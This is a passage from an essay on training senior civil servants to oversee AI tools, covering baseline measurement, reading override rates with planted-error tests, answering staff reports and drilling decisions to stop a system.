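Training for senior officials tends to focus on adoption. The UK's pathway for senior civil servants prepared them to lead the adoption of AI, and the Canada School of Public Service's *May data related opportunities* (2026) offered executives a seminar on what it takes to adopt the technology. The Straits Times reported that 150 senior leaders in Singapore have had basic digital training, and that some more recently built their own AI tools. A leader who has built a tool and seen it fail may be more realistic about the technology. But managers also need to practise deciding how much time to give officials, what to do with their reports and when to stop the system.

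Officials should start by learning to ask for a baseline. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* describes how a group of UK civil servants were advised to record processing times, staff effort and error rates before introducing AI. A benefits office that measured only processing times beforehand can show that AI made it faster, but it can't tell whether officials now make more mistakes.

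A short exercise can teach managers to interpret override rates and decision times. The trainer shows them that the override rate has fallen from 8% to 4% in three months and that the average decision now takes 48 minutes instead of 56. This could mean that the supplier has improved the model or that officials have stopped opening the files. Managers should ask whether the model has changed and order a planted-error test. If officials still find 75% of the errors, the tool has probably improved. If they find only 40%, they may have stopped checking when their targets went up, so managers should look at caseloads before blaming anyone.

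Managers also have to respond when staff report problems. The FDA and the Fabian Society want a digital platform where staff can flag specific problems with AI systems. It will be of little use if nobody answers, because officials who hear nothing back are unlikely to keep reporting. The duty manager could reply to each report on the same day and tell the whole team once a week what staff found and what she did about it.

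Finally, managers should practise stopping the AI when the evidence is incomplete. In one version, two officials report missing letters on a busy morning, the supplier insists that nothing is wrong, and the duty manager has ten minutes to decide. The fault is real in half the sessions. In the rest, the officials have overlooked a line in the summaries. The trainer should judge the manager on whether she followed the plan, given what she knew at the time. If her superiors criticise her for a false alarm that the plan allowed, she will probably wait longer next time.
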